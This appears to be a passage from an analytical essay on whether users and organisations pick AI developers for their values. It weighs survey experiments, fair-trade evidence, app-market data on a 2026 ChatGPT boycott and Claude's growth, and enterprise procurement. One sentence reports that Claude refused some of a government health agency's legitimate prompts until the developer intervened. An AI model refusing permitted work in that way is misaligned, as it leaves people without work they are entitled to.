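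That calculation treats everyone as a new user. If the hassle of switching deters existing users as much as a $5 monthly charge would, about 4 in 100 would switch instead of 10. Experiments with hypothetical products usually leave out this hassle.

An average can also mislead, because a $4 average could mean that everyone would pay $4 or that one person in ten would pay $40 and the rest nothing. Trust may work more like the second case. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI that carries out tasks for people, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay a monthly fee, but among those willing to pay, trust had no clear relationship to the amount. The survey asked about trust in AI generally, so trust in a particular developer may work differently.

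Some people may refuse to use a developer's products at any price. Ash, Capozza and Galletta, in *Demand for Conversational AI*, ran a choice experiment with 1,989 Americans and found that making a chatbot free raised interest sharply, but less so when its purpose was friendship or romance. They attribute the difference to social costs that a discount can't remove. A discount might also fail to sway a user who thinks it wrong to fund a developer, and the ratio *c*/*b* would describe that user poorly.

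### What users would pay for privacy

Zou's survey included a choice experiment. Each respondent made six choices between two hypothetical plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price, whether humans review conversations, whether the developer trains its models on them, and whether answers contain sponsored content. Respondents then named the main reason for their choice.

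| Feature | Value per month | Effect on the chance of choosing a plan | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | +11.6 points | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | +6.7 points | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | +3.1 points | 16% |
| Price | | −1 point per extra $1 | 38% |

Respondents valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for tasks they considered not sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. The value they put on avoiding training on their data rose from $2.42 to $4.35, while their dislike of sponsored answers stayed about the same. Zou suggests that people mind an employer, a contractor or a government official reading their words far more than they mind a model being trained on them, although public debate has focused on training.

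The dollar figures can make small effects look large. A promise of no human review is worth $11.20, more than half the price of a $20 subscription, yet it changes only about 12 choices in 100. Willingness to pay is a feature's effect on choices divided by the effect of an extra dollar, so it can be large even when the feature has a small effect, if price has a small effect too. Here an extra dollar changed only about one choice in 100.

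Real customers are probably more sensitive to price than Zou's estimates imply. Respondents weren't spending real money, and she excluded choices in which they took neither plan. If many respondents rejected both plans because they cost too much, excluding those choices makes users look less sensitive to price and inflates every dollar figure.

More importantly for values-based choice, the experiment varied data practices but not the developer. Someone who doesn't want strangers reading their conversations would want that privacy from any company, including one they admire. The $11.20 is what people would pay for a feature, and it doesn't show what they would pay for a developer with good values.

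It can, however, be used to estimate roughly how much a developer's values are worth to a user for selfish reasons. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that one developer will secretly break its promise not to review conversations, and a 40% chance that another will. The difference of 30 percentage points is worth 0.3 times $11.20, or $3.36 a month. This doesn't include anything the user would pay to avoid funding a company they disapprove of.

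Zou also asked what people had done about privacy. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Those who hadn't paid may still have been sincere, because some protections are free, such as using temporary chats and deleting one's history. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations.

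Users who did know had adopted 0.34 more protective tools, out of five, than similar users who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more tools. Zou concludes that people lack information more than motivation. That conclusion may be premature, because people who intend to protect themselves are also more likely to look up the policy. If she is right, though, values should be even harder to act on, since finding a data policy takes a few minutes and judging a company's conduct takes much longer.

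### Which ethical principles people prefer

A second choice experiment dealt more directly with the developer's values. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) recruited 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined using AI for medical treatment, a loan application or education, and made 11 choices between two systems. Each system came with four of 11 ethical principles, explained in short bullet points.

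Privacy had the strongest effect, followed by fairness and transparency, with sustainability and solidarity last. The differences were modest. The estimated weights imply that about 56% of people would choose a system that offered privacy over an otherwise identical one that offered solidarity instead.

Some of the bullet points described the company. "Responsibility" meant that developers accept legal liability for malfunctions and have a policy supporting whistleblowers, and "solidarity" included respect for workers' rights. Responsibility ranked sixth of the 11 principles. The two lowest-ranked principles mostly protect people other than the user, while privacy protects the user. This suggests that people care more about how a system affects them than about how its developer affects the world, although patients choosing a medical system have an unusually good reason to put themselves first.

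Results varied a lot by country. Privacy had about five times as much weight in Australia as in China, and avoiding harm about nine times as much. But Carroll and colleagues used a different recruitment panel in China, and if more of its members clicked at random, all the Chinese weights would shrink towards zero. Random clicking would not explain why Chinese participants ranked the principles in a different order, with fairness and transparency ahead of privacy.

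The researchers also sorted participants by their preferences into four groups. The last column below, calculated from each group's weights, shows the share of members who would choose a system offering their group's favourite principle over an otherwise identical one offering solidarity.

| Group | Share of participants | Favourite principle | Share choosing it over solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|
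| Ethically disengaged | 47% | Responsibility | 52% |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | Fairness | 64% |
| Privacy-centric | 13% | Privacy | 83% |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | Avoiding harm | 89% |

Nearly half the participants chose almost as if the principles made no difference. Carroll and colleagues think these people may trust institutions to supervise AI. But this group would also include participants who weren't paying attention, and the only attention check came before the choices began. A fifth of the sample, by contrast, had one strong priority. These participants are the most likely to change products over a principle, but their preferences are hidden in an average of the whole sample.

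Participants in the experiment compared AI systems that each came with four virtues and said which set they liked better. The systems had no prices and did not differ in performance, so participants didn't have to give anything up. Those in the medical scenario were more likely to be in the safety-conscious group, and they were probably thinking about harm to themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 8% of the public would choose an AI developer for its safety record.

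### The reasons users give for their choice

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) asked people directly why they use AI assistants. The survey collected 388 responses in late 2025, mostly through Reddit groups about AI and technology. A second wave of 237 people rated nine possible reasons for adopting each assistant they used, on a scale from 1 to 5.

ChatGPT users rated its design highest (4.06). Claude users rated its suitability for work highest (3.84), just ahead of the quality of its answers (3.80). DeepSeek users rated recommendations from other people at 4.02, well above its design and speed, both at 3.00. Grok users' top reason was its content policy (3.69), but only 26 people rated Grok, so the average among similar users could easily be anywhere from 3.2 to 4.2.

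The other reasons were value for money, the ability to handle images and other media, and discounts. None of the nine listed reasons concerned the company's ethics or conduct, so the survey can't show whether these affected anyone's choice. They may have influenced some of the choices attributed to recommendations, since a person might recommend Claude to a friend because they dislike OpenAI.

Grok's content policy is the item on the list closest to a question about values. But its rating combines people who only want fewer refusals with people who like what they infer about xAI from the policy.

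Awan and colleagues also asked an open-ended question about the most frustrating limitation of AI chat models. Of 170 answers, 38 mentioned invented facts and 26 mentioned censorship. Company conduct was not among the ten most common themes, but people were unlikely to bring it up when asked about the models' limitations.

The survey gives some idea of how attached paying users are to their assistant. When asked about a 25% price rise ($5 on a $20 plan), 44% of 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would keep their plan, 22% would downgrade, 20% would switch to a competitor, and 14% would stop using AI tools altogether. In the utility equation, a scandal that lowered the product's value to users by $5 would have the same effect as the price rise, so it might drive away a similar share.

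That is probably an upper limit for the public. These respondents used an average of almost three assistants, so most already had another one to switch to. They were also predicting how they would react to a hypothetical price rise.

### Fair-trade coffee and real purchases

Experiments in shops are a better test of whether people act on such preferences. In a field experiment published in 2015, Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira tested Fair Trade labels, which certify that growers received better terms, on coffee in 26 stores of an American grocery chain. Some stores displayed the Fair Trade label while others displayed a placebo label with no ethical message, and the stores later swapped. This separated the effect of Fair Trade from the effect of having any label.

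Sales of the two most popular coffees rose by almost 10% when they carried the Fair Trade label. When the researchers raised the labelled coffees' prices, sales of the more expensive one held steady after an 8% price increase, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% after a 9% increase. So some shoppers would pay more for an ethical product, while others preferred it only if it cost no extra.

For AI subscriptions, the comparison at equal prices is often the relevant one, because several developers charge about $20 a month for their standard plan and offer a free version. A user who switches for ethical reasons therefore need not pay more. They may still have to accept lower quality and the trouble of switching, which coffee drinkers hardly face.

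The label also saved shoppers much of the effort of judging the product themselves. They could see it on the shelf when they were buying, and an outside organisation backed it. An AI subscription renews automatically, without a reminder of how the developer has behaved, and no widely recognised label certifies good conduct. However, news of a scandal can reach users who weren't considering a change, and they only have to cancel once.

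People generally say they would pay more than they actually do. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues compared hypothetical with actual payments across 28 studies. The typical hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one, and some studies found far larger gaps. Dividing Zou's $11.20 by 1.35 gives about $8.30. The right correction for AI subscriptions is unknown, and it may be larger for values than for privacy, because saying you care about ethics makes you look good.

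Survey answers can overstate what people would do as customers even when respondents are honest and not just trying to look good. A survey draws people's attention to a company's ethics when they would not otherwise have thought about them, and they have to take the description as true. Carroll and colleagues point out that a customer who sees a product advertised as "privacy focused" may wonder whether this is just marketing.

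### An experiment on the developer's values

To find out whether a developer's values affect choice, researchers would need to vary what people believe about the developer while keeping the product the same. No published experiment appears to do this and then record what people choose or pay, though a few come close.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot introduced as the product of an American or a Chinese company, though everyone talked to the same OpenAI model. Before the debate, people rated the supposedly Chinese chatbot about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on benevolence and integrity. They rated its competence the same, and it changed their minds about as much as the supposedly American one did.

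So a few words about a company can lower people's opinion of its values without lowering their opinion of its product. But a company's country is a poor proxy for its conduct, and participants could not choose a different chatbot. They were persuaded equally, which suggests that people who distrust a developer may still use its assistant much as they would any other once it is in front of them.

Other work suggests that people care more about the rules than about which company is involved. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Americans judged scenarios in which a company or other organisation received someone's chatbot conversations. The user's consent affected their judgments, but it made no clear difference whether the recipient was an insurer or a big technology company, or whether it was in the United States, the European Union or China. An experiment registered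 as *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services* varies the type of provider, along with price and performance, and offers some participants a public-sector assistant. A government differs from a company in much more than its values, so this experiment wouldn't isolate the effect of values either.

A better experiment could let participants try two assistants with unfamiliar names, both running on the same model. Each would come with a short company profile, one describing a developer that delayed a release after a worrying safety test and the other describing a developer that released the model anyway. Researchers would swap the two profiles for a random half of the participants, so any overall preference for the careful developer's assistant would have to come from the profile.

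The profiles should also contain dull facts, such as the company's size and founding year, so that participants don't immediately guess the purpose. Researchers would need to check that people rate the two assistants as equally competent, as Liu and colleagues did, because people might expect a careful company to make a better product. They could offer some participants a weaker model or a higher price from the careful developer to measure how much quality and money people would give up.

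Real money would make the answers more believable. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, uses a suitable method. Participants name the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each of four assistants, and the researchers pick one assistant at random. Participants who bid at least what that assistant costs to provide get access at that cost, and the rest get nothing.

The bid decides whether people buy but not what they pay, so they do best by bidding what the subscription is worth to them. Someone who values it at $5 and bids $5 gets it for $4 if that turns out to be the price. A bid of $3 would miss that deal, and a bid of $7 would make them overpay if the price were $6. Their willingness to pay for values would be how much more they bid, on average, for the careful developer's assistant than for the careless one's.

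Using invented companies keeps people's opinions of real ones from affecting the comparison, but people have no history with invented companies. A study could instead recruit real ChatGPT subscribers, give a random half of them accurate information about AI developers, and track everyone's use for six months. The results would reflect the difficulty of switching and show whether initial disapproval lasts.

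The first experiment need not be very large. If the effect were proportional to the coffee label's, about 55% of participants, instead of 50%, would choose the careful developer's assistant. A sample of about 800 people, less than half the number in Zou's survey, would have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

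## The 2026 ChatGPT boycott and the growth of Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic lost a military contract because it would not drop two restrictions on the use of Claude, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Many people then deleted ChatGPT, downloaded Claude or did both. Unlike respondents in choice experiments, they changed what they actually used. But a lot else changed in the same weeks, and several figures reported in the press are weaker evidence than they seem.

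### From QuitGPT to first place in the App Store

The boycott began before the Pentagon dispute and for other reasons. In January, public filings showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had donated $25 million, half each, to the pro-Trump committee MAGA Inc., according to TechRadar's *QuitGPT*. A loose group of activists started a campaign called QuitGPT in response. "The spark was really the Greg Brockman donation," the organisers said in the interview *Raving Against the Machine*. Others joined because immigration authorities were using a tool built on an OpenAI model to screen job applications.

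The organisers also chose ChatGPT because they thought it was vulnerable. QuitGPT's website points out that ChatGPT was losing market share, and claims that its users are mostly young and progressive and often don't know about the alternatives. Some people also had complaints about the product. TechRadar mentions the new adverts and the retirement of GPT-4o, an older model with many fans. Someone who left over GPT-4o and signed the pledge would count as a boycotter, even though their choice wasn't based on values.

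In the Pentagon dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that Anthropic allow the military to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On Friday 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk.

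OpenAI announced its deal hours later. Sam Altman said the contract contained the same core limits Anthropic had asked for (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). A user who believed him had little reason to prefer Anthropic's position on weapons, but could still dislike how OpenAI had behaved. Some users accused OpenAI of opportunism because Altman had supported Anthropic's stand before OpenAI took over the work. The following Monday, Altman wrote that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*).

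Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on Saturday 28 February. The chart reflects recent downloads, so it doesn't show which app has more users. ChatGPT still had more US downloads that day, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), the March edition of the analytics firm's monthly brief. Claude ranked fifth on Google's app store the following Monday.

Claude had also already risen much of the way up the App Store rankings. Sensor Tower put it 124th on 28 January, and Quiroz-Gutierrez put it 42nd just before Anthropic's Super Bowl adverts in early February. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that it then stayed in the top ten, but Sensor Tower reports that it rose more than 20 places between 22 February and reaching first place, which an app in the top ten couldn't do. By either account, Claude had passed about a hundred apps before Anthropic lost the contract, though climbing the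 last few places presumably takes far more downloads than climbing the first hundred.

### The surge in uninstalls

The best-known figure about the boycott comes from Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February, to nearly four times Friday's number, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Sensor Tower didn't publish the number of uninstalls for either day, so the people who removed the app could still be a tiny share of ChatGPT's users.

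For comparison, Lee wrote that ChatGPT had averaged "a 9% DoD uninstall rate" over the previous 30 days, where DoD means day over day. Politis' *ChatGPT Uninstalls in US Surge 295% After DoD Partnership Announcement* reported this as "daily uninstall rates of around 9 per cent", as though 9% of users normally removed the app each day. That can't be right, because ChatGPT would then lose 94% of its existing users every month, and more than a third of users would have uninstalled it on the day of the surge.

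The 9% is almost certainly the average daily change in the number of uninstalls, but that doesn't mean uninstalls were climbing steadily. If uninstalls double one day and halve the next, the average daily change is +25%, even though the number is back where it started.

Comparisons over longer periods are more useful because one Friday could have been unusually quiet. Lee found that uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days. In June, *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), also for Sensor Tower, put the peak in the week of 9 to 15 March, again at about three times the average. So the reaction lasted at least two weeks.

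The number of extra users ChatGPT lost depends on its normal daily uninstall rate, which is missing from the data. If 1 in 5,000 US users removes the app on a normal day, two weeks at triple that rate would remove an extra 0.6% or so of US users. If the normal rate is 1 in 500, the extra loss would be about 6%.

People who delete the app can also keep using ChatGPT in a browser, and deleting it doesn't cancel a subscription. The number of people still using ChatGPT is therefore a better measure. Its US daily users fell 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but some of that drop came from fewer people using chatbots for work at the weekend. Lee reports a fall of 2% from the previous week. She also reports that US visits to ChatGPT's website were down 17% on the Sunday against "the previous week", but the comparison date she gives, 23 February, was a Monday. If she did compare a Sunday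 with a Monday, much of that fall would also be due to the weekend.

One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775% on the Saturday, and people posted more than 5,000 on the Monday. This is decent evidence that people were angry, but a review takes only a few seconds, and someone can leave one and keep using ChatGPT.

### How many people joined the boycott

QuitGPT's own count grew quickly. In February, TechRadar reported that more than 17,000 people had signed a pledge saying they had cancelled their ChatGPT subscription or intended to, and Futurism reported that the campaign claimed over 700,000 supporters. By early March, the campaign claimed 2.5 million.

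The figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. According to a footnote on QuitGPT's website, people who "have taken action" either joined on the site or shared the campaign on social media, so the total would include someone who reposted a QuitGPT graphic and kept using ChatGPT. The pledge count is closer to the number of people who quit, but it also includes people who only meant to. Nobody outside the campaign seems to have checked either number.

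OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February, according to The American Bazaar. Even if the 2.5 million figure is accurate, the campaign's supporters would equal only about 0.3% of that number.

Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* estimates how much revenue OpenAI would lose in a larger boycott. It assumes that 10 million users leave, four times the number the campaign claimed, and that 5% of them had been paying. OpenAI would then lose 500,000 subscribers and about $10 million a month, or $120 million a year. That is 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion in revenue that Alberto says the company was aiming for in 2026.

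The 5% may be too low, because the campaign asks people to cancel paid plans. At the other extreme, if all 2.5 million had been paying $20 a month and stopped, OpenAI would lose $600 million a year, or 2% of its target, and about 7% of the 35 million individual subscribers that Alberto says it has. Managers would notice losses of that size. The true figure is probably much nearer the bottom of the range, because people could be counted just for sharing a post.

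Alberto also compares the boycott with a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which small groups settled on a convention and then abandoned it once a quarter of the members pushed for another. A quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 225 million people. He admits that the comparison is loose, and I would use it only to illustrate scale. People in that kind of experiment gain by doing what the others do, whereas ChatGPT drafts an email equally well whether or not a user's friends have left.

 

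### Whether people left ChatGPT for Claude

Ipsos surveyed American adults for Epoch AI three times that spring and asked which assistants they had used in the past week. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| Survey dates | Respondents | Used Claude in the past week | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 March | 2,021 | 3.0% | 2.4% to 3.6% |
| 13 to 15 March | 2,028 | 4.4% | 3.7% to 5.2% |
| 3 to 5 April | 1,020 | 4.3% | 3.4% to 5.4% |

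A rise of 1.4 points represents nearly four million adults. But only 50 to 90 people in each survey used Claude, and the upward trend barely passes a one-sided significance test (p = 0.045). Epoch AI notes that the trend would not pass after correction for the ten services in the survey. The first survey also took place several days after Claude reached first place, so the surveys don't show how many people used Claude before the dispute. If many people had already started using Claude by 3 March, the surveys understate the rise.

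Apptopia's estimates do cover the months before. They count daily users of mobile apps in the United States.

| 2026 | Claude downloads (millions) | Claude's share of daily users | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.67 | 1.5% | 45.3% |
| February | about 2.6 | about 4% | 42% |
| March | 7.4 | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | | 13.1% | 38.1% |

ChatGPT lost 3.3 points of share in February, nearly all of it before the Pentagon deal, and another 3.3 points in March, after the deal, so its decline didn't visibly speed up. But Claude's share rose more than twice as much in March as in February.

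Claude also gained several times as many daily users as ChatGPT lost. Apptopia says the market grew 5% from February to March. If that refers to daily users, there were 105 in March for every 100 in February, counting a person once for each app they used. Of these, ChatGPT went from 42 to about 41, and Claude from 4 to between 10 and 11.

Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor at the University of Maryland, described the same pattern in April, telling the Robert H. Smith School of Business that OpenAI's active users were "basically flat in the immediate aftermath", while Anthropic's "went way up". He thinks the boycott drew new attention to AI assistants in general. His own study of the market ended in December 2025, so these comments describe later data rather than its findings. OpenAI's total could also have stayed flat because new users replaced people who left.

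Data on people who use both apps give a rough limit on how many left ChatGPT for Claude. In January, 1.4% of ChatGPT's mobile users in the United States also used Claude, and 58.3% of Claude's also used ChatGPT. By May these figures had risen to 3.7% and 65.8%, and Apptopia concludes that Claude "is not stealing consumers on mobile from ChatGPT".

The percentages can be turned into numbers of people:

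| For every 1,000 ChatGPT users | January | May |
|---|---|---|
| Claude users who also used ChatGPT | 14 | 37 |
| Claude users who didn't use ChatGPT | 10 | 19 |
| All Claude users | 24 | 56 |

So Apptopia's conclusion is a little too strong. The number of people using Claude without ChatGPT roughly doubled, and some of them had presumably quit ChatGPT. But even if all nine additional users had, they would be less than 1% of ChatGPT's users. Most of the new Claude users kept both apps. These figures leave out anyone who quit ChatGPT for Gemini or gave up chatbots, and they would also miss anyone who deleted the ChatGPT app but kept using the website at work.

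Huang writes that many people who uninstalled ChatGPT "appeared to switch to Claude", but gives no number. The two firms' findings are compatible if a modest group switched and a much larger one added Claude while keeping ChatGPT.

### What people paid for

Curiosity is less likely to explain payments. The card-data firm Indagari, which analyses the transactions of about 28 million US consumers, found that the number paying for Claude grew about 75% between January and mid-May. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that growth continued after a spike in sign-ups in March.

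Anthropic made a larger claim earlier, telling TechCrunch in March that paid subscriptions had more than doubled since the start of the year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions*. The company counts subscribers everywhere, while Indagari's data cover only some American cards and include people who pay for Claude through the API. Those differences could explain the gap, but nobody outside Anthropic can check.

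Alberto was already quoting the claim that subscriptions had doubled in the first days of March, less than a week after Anthropic lost the contract. Unless subscriptions surged in those few days, much of the doubling came before the loss. Indagari's earlier data fit this, showing record spending between January and February and record numbers of former Claude users returning in February.

Mobile payments grew much faster. The data firm AppMagic estimates that consumers spent $7.5 million on Claude's mobile app in January and $97.2 million in July, while spending on ChatGPT's app rose 28% to $312.2 million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026). Claude's increase was thirteenfold, compared with Indagari's 75% over a shorter period. AppMagic leaves out subscriptions bought on the web, so part of the increase may come from people paying through their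 phones instead of the website. Indagari's figure is the better guide to how many Americans were paying.

### Other explanations for Claude's growth

In its March brief, Apptopia rejects the boycott as the main cause of Claude's success, which it calls "largely a case of product advancement and app install campaigns, not necessarily consumer support". Claude had been gaining since late January, and its monthly churn (the share of users who stop using the app) had fallen from 55% in August to 36% in February, an improvement too early for the dispute to have caused.

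But that brief covers only the period up to 1 March. A month later, Apptopia's head of research, Tom Grant, said the tripling of Claude's daily users in March "looks like a step function, not a trend line".

How much of the March surge was due to the dispute depends on how many downloads Claude would have had without it. Claude's US downloads rose by about 1.9 million from January to February. If they had risen by the same number again, March would have had 4.5 million downloads, about 2.9 million fewer than it did. But February's downloads were also nearly four times January's, and at that rate of growth March would have had about 10 million, more than it did. Neither assumption is especially plausible, and monthly totals can't show how much of the surge the dispute caused.

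Daily figures are better evidence. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day, doubling in two days. From 1 to 5 March, Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT, which hasn't happened since, at least up to June. The news about the Pentagon is the obvious cause of the jump in late February, because the Super Bowl had been three weeks earlier and a reputation for good coding spreads more gradually.

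But news can raise downloads without changing anyone's opinion of a company's values. Millions of people heard of Claude for the first time or were reminded of it, and some would have been curious whichever side they took. Gemini had no part in the dispute, yet its US downloads rose 9% over the same two days, compared with a usual daily change of about 2%.

ChatGPT's downloads rose 14% on the Friday, when the news was about Anthropic, then fell 13% on the Saturday, when the news was about OpenAI's deal. That put them back at about Thursday's level. If all publicity increased downloads, ChatGPT's should have risen on Saturday too. This is only one weekend, but it suggests that what the news was about also affected people's choices.

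The effect of advertising is harder to separate from that of the boycott. Claude climbed the chart after the Super Bowl adverts, and Huang reports that in the first quarter Anthropic's advertising spending rose 1,184% from a year earlier, while OpenAI's rose more than 800%. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that almost none of the visits to Claude's website came from paid links. This is weak evidence about the effect of the Super Bowl adverts, because someone who sees an advert on television and types in the address counts as a direct visitor.

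Claude's appeal to programmers probably explains more of its growth later in the spring. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, already had a strong following, and in June the education site DataCamp said that "Claude" had become its most popular search term, ahead of "AI". People who look for a course on Claude want to use it, and approval of Anthropic alone wouldn't lead them to look for one.

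Lee points out that Anthropic had also recently made it possible to import saved memories from another assistant. This could have increased the effect of the dispute, because someone who already disapproved of OpenAI but didn't want to start again with an empty history could now leave more easily. Such a choice would be based on values even though it depended on the new feature, which is one reason it makes little sense to divide Claude's growth into percentages for each cause.

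ChatGPT began losing market share long before the boycott. According to Fortune (2026), the fall from 69% to 45% that Bregman cites took place between January 2025 and January 2026. Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2% over the same year and Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%, so most of the early gains went to companies that had not refused any Pentagon request. Some people were also already moving to Claude. In the late 2025 survey by Awan and colleagues, 14 people had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 of them from ChatGPT.

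Some users do say that ethics influenced them. In April the newsletter The Neuron asked its readers which AI tool they used most, and 46% of 3,143 voters chose Claude, while 25% chose ChatGPT. *Claude Beat ChatGPT 2-to-1 in Reader Poll (Here's Why)* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Claude's supporters praised its coding and writing but also mentioned the Pentagon deal surprisingly often. One wanted "a company that cares to try for good outcomes". ChatGPT's users mentioned price, habit and the context it already had on their projects.

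The poll's respondents were readers of an AI newsletter who chose to vote, and Harvey doesn't say how many mentioned ethics. The poll shows that such people exist, but not how common they are or whether those who praised both Claude's code and Anthropic's conduct would have switched for the code alone.

The dispute probably caused most of the jump in the first days of March, because no other known event that weekend fits the timing as closely. It accounts for much less of the earlier growth, and its contribution to the later growth is unknown.

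### Whether the new users stayed

The people who downloaded Claude in protest don't all seem to have gone back to ChatGPT by April. Claude's share of US daily users kept rising until July, when it reached 16.6%. It then slipped to 14.4% in August, when Claude's daily users were 12.4% below their June peak, according to Apptopia. But daily users of all chatbot apps had also fallen, to 13.9% below their May peak, excluding Microsoft's Copilot, which was being merged into another app.

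Downloads fell further, from 7.4 million in March to 3.26 million in September, according to Big Technology. September's figure was still almost five times January's. Downloads recovered to about 4 million in October, according to Head Topics' *Apptopiaデータ分析*, but that article summarizes Apptopia's data carelessly and credits Meta's Muse app to Anthropic.

Evidence on whether Claude kept its new users is mixed. Rijo reports that Similarweb found 45% of new users of Claude's website were still using it six months later, up from 25%. He was writing in late September, so those users must have joined by late March and could include some who came because of the dispute. But NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger* cites receipt data from the research firm YipitData showing that Claude added subscribers more slowly in July and August and lost more of them. It also cites an estimate that ChatGPT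 still had about three times as many paying consumers in the United States.

None of these firms has published separate figures for people who joined in the week of the dispute, so it's hard to say whether the protesters stayed longer or left sooner than other users. High turnover is normal in this market. Apptopia found in the spring that half of all casual users of AI apps stopped using them in any given month, and that about a quarter of those who had stopped came back the next month. A protester who stopped using Claude in May may therefore have behaved no differently from other users.

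Someone who downloaded Claude out of anger at OpenAI may have stayed because it writes better code, so their decision to stay might not be based on values even if their original choice was.

### What a causal study would need

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of the dispute on what people use. It is hard to estimate what would have happened without the dispute, because all the trends had already begun and the same news also affected the apps Claude might be compared with.

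Researchers could compare Democratic and Republican counties, because Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to side with Anthropic, while the Super Bowl adverts and the import feature reached both. Suppose ChatGPT's daily users fell by 5% in strongly Democratic counties and 2% in strongly Republican ones, after moving in parallel for months. The 3-point difference would estimate how much more the dispute affected the Democratic counties. Researchers would have to allow for the number of programmers in each county, since programmers cluster in Democratic cities and had other reasons to choose Claude.

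That wouldn't separate values from party loyalty. A Democrat might leave ChatGPT because of surveillance, or just because Trump had attacked its rival. It also wouldn't fully separate values from publicity, because Democrats were already more likely to have heard of Anthropic.

Following individuals would be better. A polling firm that had asked people about AI developers in January could ask the same people what they had heard about the dispute and, with their permission, record which assistants they used before and after it. If people who had heard about the dispute and agreed with the Pentagon took up Claude as often as those who agreed with Anthropic, publicity would be a better explanation than values. Values would be the better explanation if only Anthropic's supporters took it up. The January answers are essential because people may come to agree with Anthropic after switching to Claude.

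OpenAI and Anthropic could answer part of the question from their own records. OpenAI knows how many subscribers cancelled each day, how many of them had been paying for a year or more, and how many have since come back. Anthropic knows how many of the people who signed up on 28 February were still paying in the autumn. But both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public, so each has a reason to release only the numbers that suit it.

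## How businesses and governments weigh a developer's values

People who use an AI assistant at work often didn't choose it. Someone who quits ChatGPT at home may still use it at work because their employer pays for it. Organisations also provide much of the developers' revenue. Reuters reported in October 2025 that business customers provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and early in 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the share at OpenAI was about 40%.

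A single buyer can move many users at once. If a firm that pays $30 a month for each of 5,000 employees switches developers, the old developer loses $1.8 million a year, as much as if 7,500 people had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription.

### Where values enter a purchase

Large organisations usually check a supplier's security, negotiate legal terms, test the product, compare prices and ask whether the supply will last. Few publish the details. The Pentagon's purchase of Claude is an exception because the two sides went to court, and the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes much of what happened.

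In a security review, the buyer asks where its data will be stored and who can read it. A developer's values are only indirect evidence of how it will handle that data. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects, and after that a general impression of the company's character could add little to what the Pentagon had learned.

The legal terms include a usage policy, which turns some of the developer's values into contract clauses. The Pentagon's version of Anthropic's policy allowed offensive cyber operations and analyzing foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. A buyer who rejects such a clause may object to the product rather than the company.

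During a trial, staff try the model on their own work and see the developer's caution when the model refuses a request. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Values matter less when buyers compare prices, especially in public bodies, whose purchasing rules often stop managers from giving a bid a lower score because they personally disapprove of the developer.

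Buyers find it harder to judge whether a developer will keep supplying its model. A developer with firm principles might withdraw its model from a use it comes to oppose, and a careless one might lose access to a market after a scandal. Since February 2026, buyers have also had to consider whether the government will punish their supplier.

Some organisations have supplier-ethics rules that exclude certain companies regardless of what they offer. These rules produce the clearest values-based choices, but they can be crude. For example, a rule against military suppliers would exclude both OpenAI and Anthropic. Other buyers worry about their own reputation and may avoid a developer that their customers dislike.

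Two of the best-known surveys of business buyers come from investors in AI developers. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, found in mid-2025 that only 11% of the firms it surveyed had switched model supplier in the past year, and that buyers cared more about performance than price when choosing a model. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, reported the same year that large companies were starting to buy models much as they buy other software, with close attention to security and cost. Each investor gains if the developer it backs looks like the safe choice for businesses, so their market-share figures are more suspect than their findings about how companies buy. Both surveys predate the Pentagon dispute.

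### What the Pentagon wanted

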